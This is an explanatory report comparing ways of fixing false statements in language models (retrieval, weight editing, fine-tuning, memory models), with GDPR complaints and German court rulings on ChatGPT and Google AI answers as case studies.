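Ordinary retrieval did better than fine-tuning on recent facts but much worse on older ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the past fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers added retrieval. The store held nothing from before 2024, so anything the search returned for those questions was a false activation. Retrieval could cause the same error on the *Chevron* question about 2010.

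Chronos, the researchers' own retrieval method, first works out which period a question is about. It then ranks each stored fact by

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the time between the fact's date and that period, τ controls how quickly the score falls with time, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Next, the model recalls relevant earlier events from its own weights, and the software puts these and the retrieved facts on a timeline. The model can also search for missing facts before it answers.

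With GPT-4o, Chronos answered 64% of questions about the past correctly. Without the step in which the model recalls earlier events, accuracy fell to 6%, even though the ranking still took dates into account. Ranking by date therefore isn't enough when the store holds nothing from the right period. The revised *Chevron* record reduces this risk by including the old rule.

### Newer results for weight editing

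*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* compared retrieval with editing, varying the number of edits and the complexity of the facts. A simple retrieval system beat every weight-changing method in every condition, and the edits consistently damaged the models' core abilities.

The paper offers a geometric explanation for the damage. A model's internal activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the activations by c in a direction where they normally vary by about s, the relative disturbance is

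R = |c| / s

A shift of 0.1 is minor where s is 10 (R = 0.01) but very large where s is 0.001 (R = 100). In each layer measured in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest variation was more than four million times the smallest. This explains how a small edit could do wide damage, but it doesn't prove that it must, because the paper doesn't assume that the weakest directions carry meaning.

Recent editing methods have the same trade-off that a similarity threshold creates in retrieval, between applying an edit to rephrased questions and leaving unrelated answers unchanged. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) made 839 edits to Llama 3.1 8B with AlphaEdit. The model gave the new answer to 98% of the edited questions and 81% of rephrasings, but only about a third of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Their own method, ALOE, adds a gate for each edit inside one layer of the model. Across three models and three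 benchmarks, it left at least 98% of unrelated answers unchanged but gave the new answer to only 22% to 47% of rephrasings. They didn't compare either method with retrieval.

Most of these tests concern facts that changed. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers claims that were never true, in this case software packages that models invent when asked for recommendations. Attackers can register malicious code under the invented names. The researchers trained small adapters to favor real package names over invented ones, which cut the rate of invented packages by 80% on the prompts used for training and 65% on new ones, but by only 13% when the models wrote code. They compared their method with full fine-tuning and other editors but not with retrieval. Checking each name against the official package list would be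 an obvious alternative, and would also cover names the model hasn't invented yet.

### A separate model as the memory

New knowledge can also go into the weights of a second, smaller model. In *MeMo*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn a collection of documents into questions and answers, including some that combined several documents. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter memory model on these questions and answers. When a user asks a question, the main model breaks it into smaller questions, sends them to the memory model, and writes an answer from the replies. The main model can be rented because its weights don't change.

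With Gemini 3 Flash as the main model, MeMo answered 53.6% of questions about books and film scripts correctly, compared with 26.6% for the best retrieval system. On two tests that drew on many separate documents, it led by only 0.3 and 3.2 points. Adding irrelevant documents lowered the two strongest retrieval systems' accuracy by about 5 to 6 points but hardly affected MeMo's. The added documents were off topic rather than outdated. If the training collection contained forty years of opinions applying *Chevron*, the memory model might learn the old rule along with the new one.

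Updates are MeMo's main weakness as a way to correct errors. Suppose documents arrive in K equal batches and training on one batch takes c hours. Retraining on all the documents so far after each batch takes c × K(K + 1)/2 hours in total, while training a new memory model on each batch and merging them takes c × K hours. In the tests, c was about 24 on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten batches would take about 1,320 hours with full retraining and 240 with merging. But merging just two models lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini as the main model. With a weaker main model, accuracy fell from 26.9% to 15.8%, below the best retrieval system's 21.4%.

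VentureBeat reports that preparing the training questions took about 240 GPU-hours and training MeMo's memory model took another 180. The developers recommend retrieval when the answer is in a single document or has a well-defined source, which is true of most correction records. VentureBeat adds that retrieval is better when information changes quickly and users need exact citations, because the memory model takes a lot of compute to train and its answers are hard to trace to a source. MeMo may be more useful for slowly changing background knowledge, with retrieval used for corrections.

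### The three approaches side by side

Several of the practical differences are inferred from how the methods work rather than from experiments. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), researchers building an assistant for live events chose retrieval because they could refresh the catalog without retraining and inspect the search separately, but they didn't build a fine-tuned version for comparison. None of the comparisons above measured whether removing one correction restores the original answer.

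In the table below, WikiBigEdit percentages are final scores, and MedKIT points are changes from the original score. Both studies tested small models, so a current frontier model could produce quite different results.

| | Retrieval | Weight editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | WikiBigEdit: 97%. MedKIT: +11 points. | WikiBigEdit: ROME and MEMIT collapsed. MedKIT: +21 points with MEMIT. | WikiBigEdit: 63% with merging. MedKIT: +64 points with SEEKR. |
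| Paraphrases | WikiBigEdit: 84%. MedKIT: −1 point. | MedKIT: +12 points with MEMIT. | WikiBigEdit: 58% with merging. MedKIT: +51 points with SEEKR. |
| Consequences | WikiBigEdit: 49% on questions combining two updates, up from 40%. | *RAG or Learning?*: 0% with ROME and MEMIT on facts about several subjects. | WikiBigEdit: 47% with merging on questions combining two updates, up from 40%. |
| Side effects | *RAG or Learning?*: GPT-4o fell from 61% to 10% on questions about the past. | MedKIT: −27 points on unrelated questions with MEMIT. Anand: worse judgment of conflicting documents. | MedKIT: −21 points on unrelated questions for one of five models with SEEKR. |
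| Cost per query | WikiBigEdit: up to twice the time. | MedKIT: normal speed with MEMIT, but far slower with WISE, which standard fast serving software couldn't run. | WikiBigEdit: almost no extra time. |
| Undoing one correction | Untested. Staff can delete the record. | Untested. Restoring saved weights also removes later edits. | Untested. Removing an adapter removes every correction in it. |
| Access required | *RAG or Learning?*: worked with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both rented models. | MedKIT: tested only on models with downloadable weights. | Slocum and colleagues: worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Otherwise it needs the weights. |

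## Correcting, blocking and erasing false statements in public assistants

In an experiment, the researchers know which method changed an answer, but when a company fixes a false statement in a public assistant, outsiders usually see only that the answer is different. People use the word "fix" for three outcomes. *Correction* means that the assistant now states the right fact. *Blocking* means that it no longer answers questions on the subject. *Erasure* means that the weights no longer lead the model to make the false statement.

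| Outcome | Answer to "Do courts still defer to agencies under *Chevron*?" | Answer with search and filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by retrieval | No, not since June 2024. | The old claim can return. |
| Blocking | The assistant declines to answer. | The old claim can return. |
| Erasure | The right answer or none, but not the old claim. | The same. |

Retrieval can correct an answer without erasing anything because it changes only the context. If the search misses the record, the model answers from the same weights as before.

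Erasure is hard to define for a claim that the model invented. The training text may never have contained the claim, so there may be no single stored fact to remove. In practice, erasing such a claim means making the model very unlikely to produce it again.

### A birth date that OpenAI could block but not correct

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organization noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT, which had repeatedly given a wrong birth date for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person.

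According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or delete the date, arguing that it couldn't correct data in the system. OpenAI could block answers to prompts containing Schrems's name, but only by also suppressing everything else about him.

A filter on a name is easy to build but far too broad, because it blocks every accurate answer about the person's work along with the wrong birth date. A narrower filter could look for the wrong date in the draft answer, but the model might then produce a different wrong date.

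A correction record could have supplied the right date, but OpenAI would then have had to store the date and show it to anyone who asked, which the person may not want. The record could instead state that no reliable birth date is available. This would block only the birth date, and it would meet one of noyb's objections, that ChatGPT guessed when it could have told users it lacked the data.

OpenAI also introduced a form for requesting the removal of personal data. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* describes the form as limiting the damage without solving the underlying problem.

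The complaint has moved slowly. Austria's authority decided in September 2024 that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and the case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The last entry in noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, is from January 2025, when the Irish commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. The log still listed the case as pending in late 2025, 19 months after noyb filed the complaint.

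### A false murder conviction and a product update

The second complaint concerned a Norwegian man with no public role who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had never faced a criminal charge. The answer got his hometown and the number of his sons right, which made the story more believable.

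ChatGPT had stopped telling this story by the time noyb filed its complaint in March 2025, but explanations for the change differ in confidence. In the complaint, noyb (2025) wrote that OpenAI had released a new model with web search, which "might mean" that a repeat was less likely. *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb's public statement from the same day, attributes the change to ChatGPT searching the internet when a user asks who someone is. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version "which has since been enhanced with online search capabilities".

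Search plausibly ended the false story. A model with almost no information about a private person may invent a biography, whereas searching for the name gives it either real pages to draw on or an empty result. But the new model and the search feature arrived together, so the new weights alone could have ended the story. OpenAI could also have added a filter without announcing it. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask the new model the same question many times with search turned off, and noyb reports no such test.

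Chance could play a part as well, because answers vary between runs. Suppose someone asks the question 20 times and never sees the false story. The true rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would give 20 harmless answers in a row about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

It is also unclear whether this was a correction in the strict sense. The public statement says that ChatGPT stopped calling the man a murderer, but it doesn't describe what ChatGPT now tells users about him.

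Noyb worried that the false story might persist in the original conversation, which was still stored, and in the model itself. Changes to the model or its search don't affect saved conversations. OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, so the story could even have entered a later version of the model that way. In noyb's view, the man can't be sure the claim is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

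The complaint asks for less than that. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about the man. Some of the experiments on weight changes suggest that fine-tuning could change the answer and still leave the old claim recoverable, so the order might not meet noyb's own standard.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads this case too. In November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb's case page still listed it as pending.

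### What the GDPR requires

Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Norway also applies. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The *controller* (whoever decides why and how to process the data) must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. Under the article, accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing.

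Article 16 gives people the right to have a controller correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay. Article 17(1) gives them the right to have their data erased, also without undue delay, but only on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. IMY (2025), Sweden's data protection authority, set out this right to erasure in an unrelated case about an airline.

These articles don't mention language models, so how they apply depends largely on what counts as the inaccurate data, which could be the answer on the user's screen, the saved conversation or the weights. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an invented statement counts as personal data if it appears factual and not if it appears fictional. The murder story would clearly count, since it used the man's full name and real details of his life. But the test applies to what the model writes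 and doesn't settle whether the weights contain personal data about him.

A company could reasonably argue that correcting the answer is enough. The law requires reasonable steps, and retraining a large model to remove one birth date would be expensive and could change many other answers. An assistant's purpose is to answer questions, so arguably the accuracy of its answers is what matters. Most of the harm also comes from people reading the false claim, and noyb accepts that the damage may be smaller if nobody sees it.

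noyb counters that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shares, so a company can't hide false information from users and keep processing it. The person also can't check what data remains. In both cases, noyb says OpenAI failed to give people proper access to the data it holds on them, which Article 15 requires.

Article 16 also lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement, which is much like a correction record. This provision doesn't help with a false claim that someone was convicted of murder, though, because the claim is inaccurate and not merely incomplete.

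The argument that correcting the answers is enough is strongest when the company can show that the correction appears every time the question comes up. It is much weaker if the false claim returns whenever search is off, because some users then still receive inaccurate data. A company could therefore breach the accuracy duty even if the law covered only answers, not weights.

No regulator or court seems to have settled this question. The logs contain no decision on either noyb complaint. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

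### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German courts have gone further in cases about Google's AI-written search answers. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled for a publishing house and its subsidiary. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results, had included claims that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changed its name to avoid identification. They also linked it to firms with which it had no connection. A user could reach this text by typing the company's name and accepting "scam", which Google's search box suggested.

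The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning didn't mention the publisher. The error therefore seems to have arisen when the model combined documents about separate companies. Erasing information from the model's weights might not have prevented it. The judgment suggests a different remedy, comparing each overview with the pages it draws on. The court found that Google could have done this without contacting the people who wrote them.

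The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Later versions of the overviews told users not to confuse the publisher with a "dubious" firm mentioned in similar contexts. This is a correction, but it still puts the publisher's name beside an accusation of fraud. A correction record stating that the Norwegian man has never murdered anyone would have the same drawback. If the software retrieved that record for an ordinary question about him, it could introduce the accusation to people who had never heard it.

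Google told the court that a revision "through machine learning" had made the original text unavailable, so there was no longer any risk of a repeat. The court disagreed because Google had given no binding promise backed by a penalty and, even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would show the claims again. The judges did not need to know what had changed inside the system to reach this conclusion.

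The court prohibited most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused to prohibit a claim about working with a debt-collection firm, which the publisher hadn't shown to be false or damaging enough, and a statement that didn't appear in the overviews.

The order requires Google to stop making the statements. It doesn't require the overviews to state the right facts, and it doesn't mention weights, so Google could comply by blocking overviews for these searches. The court relied on German law protecting a business's reputation. The GDPR played no part because it protects people, not companies.

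Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability more unusual than the false statement. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and should be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It also rejected the argument that users know to check the links. That reasoning is close to noyb's objection to OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. ASIS International reports that Google announced an appeal.

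### The Aachen ruling on AI Mode

A second case concerned AI Mode, a separate part of Google Search that writes longer answers. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) describes how a doctor and former professor learned in August 2026 that a search for his name and the German word for a suspension from work produced a detailed answer. It said he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

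The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A formal warning from his lawyer in September had no effect either. When he searched again with more words, similar texts appeared. A regional court in Aachen then issued an injunction barring Google from showing the false answers, as *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported on 8 October.

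A filter or record that matched only the original pair of search terms would have missed the second search. A better record would state that the two professors are different people and give details that distinguish them, such as where each worked.

### Fixes that cover only one product

A correction made by retrieval applies only in the product that runs the search. The Munich order is similarly limited, because it describes the statements as they appeared in AI Overviews and doesn't mention AI Mode or Google's other assistants.

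The gap is widest when other businesses use the same model through a developer interface. They get the model without the rest of the consumer product, and usually have to turn on web search or connect a document store themselves. If an operator adds the *Chevron* record to its own assistant, a law firm that uses the same model through the developer interface can still get the old rule.

Even within one product, the assistant may not search every time. Suppose a model repeats a false claim in 1% of answers when it searches and in 40% when it doesn't. If it searches for 90% of the relevant questions, the overall rate is

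0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049

or about 5%. More than four-fifths of the remaining false answers come from the one question in ten for which the assistant didn't search. A developer who uses the model without search would see the full 40%.

Corrections and filters can also fail across languages. A keyword search is unlikely to match an English record to a question in Norwegian, and a filter that looks for a name in Latin letters will miss the same name in Greek or Cyrillic. Some embedding models can match texts across languages, but staff would need to test the similarity threshold again for each language.

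Erasing a claim from the weights would cover all these uses of that version of the model, but not older versions that customers still rent. Many versions stay available for months after a newer one appears.

### Working out which fix a company made

Companies seldom disclose how they fixed a false statement. OpenAI mentioned search but didn't explain what had stopped the murder story, and Google's explanation to the Munich court was little more than the phrase "machine learning". So these cases can't show how often retrieval succeeds, or whether it caused a particular change. They also overrepresent failures, since people whose complaints are resolved quickly have little reason to go to court.

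An outsider can narrow down the possibilities by changing one condition at a time.

| Test | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Ask with search on, then off | If the false claim returns, the fix depends on search. |
| Ask a harmless question about the same person | A refusal suggests a filter on the name. |
| Ask the same model through the developer interface | If the claim returns, the fix belongs to the consumer product. |
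| Reword the question or change its language | If the claim returns, the fix depends on wording. |

Each test needs many repetitions, for the same reason that 20 harmless answers proved little about the murder story. Passing all four tests still wouldn't prove that the false statement was erased, because the company may also run a filter on its developer interface. The company can find out by running the model without filters, search or added instructions. If the model's weights are downloadable, anyone with suitable hardware can do the same.
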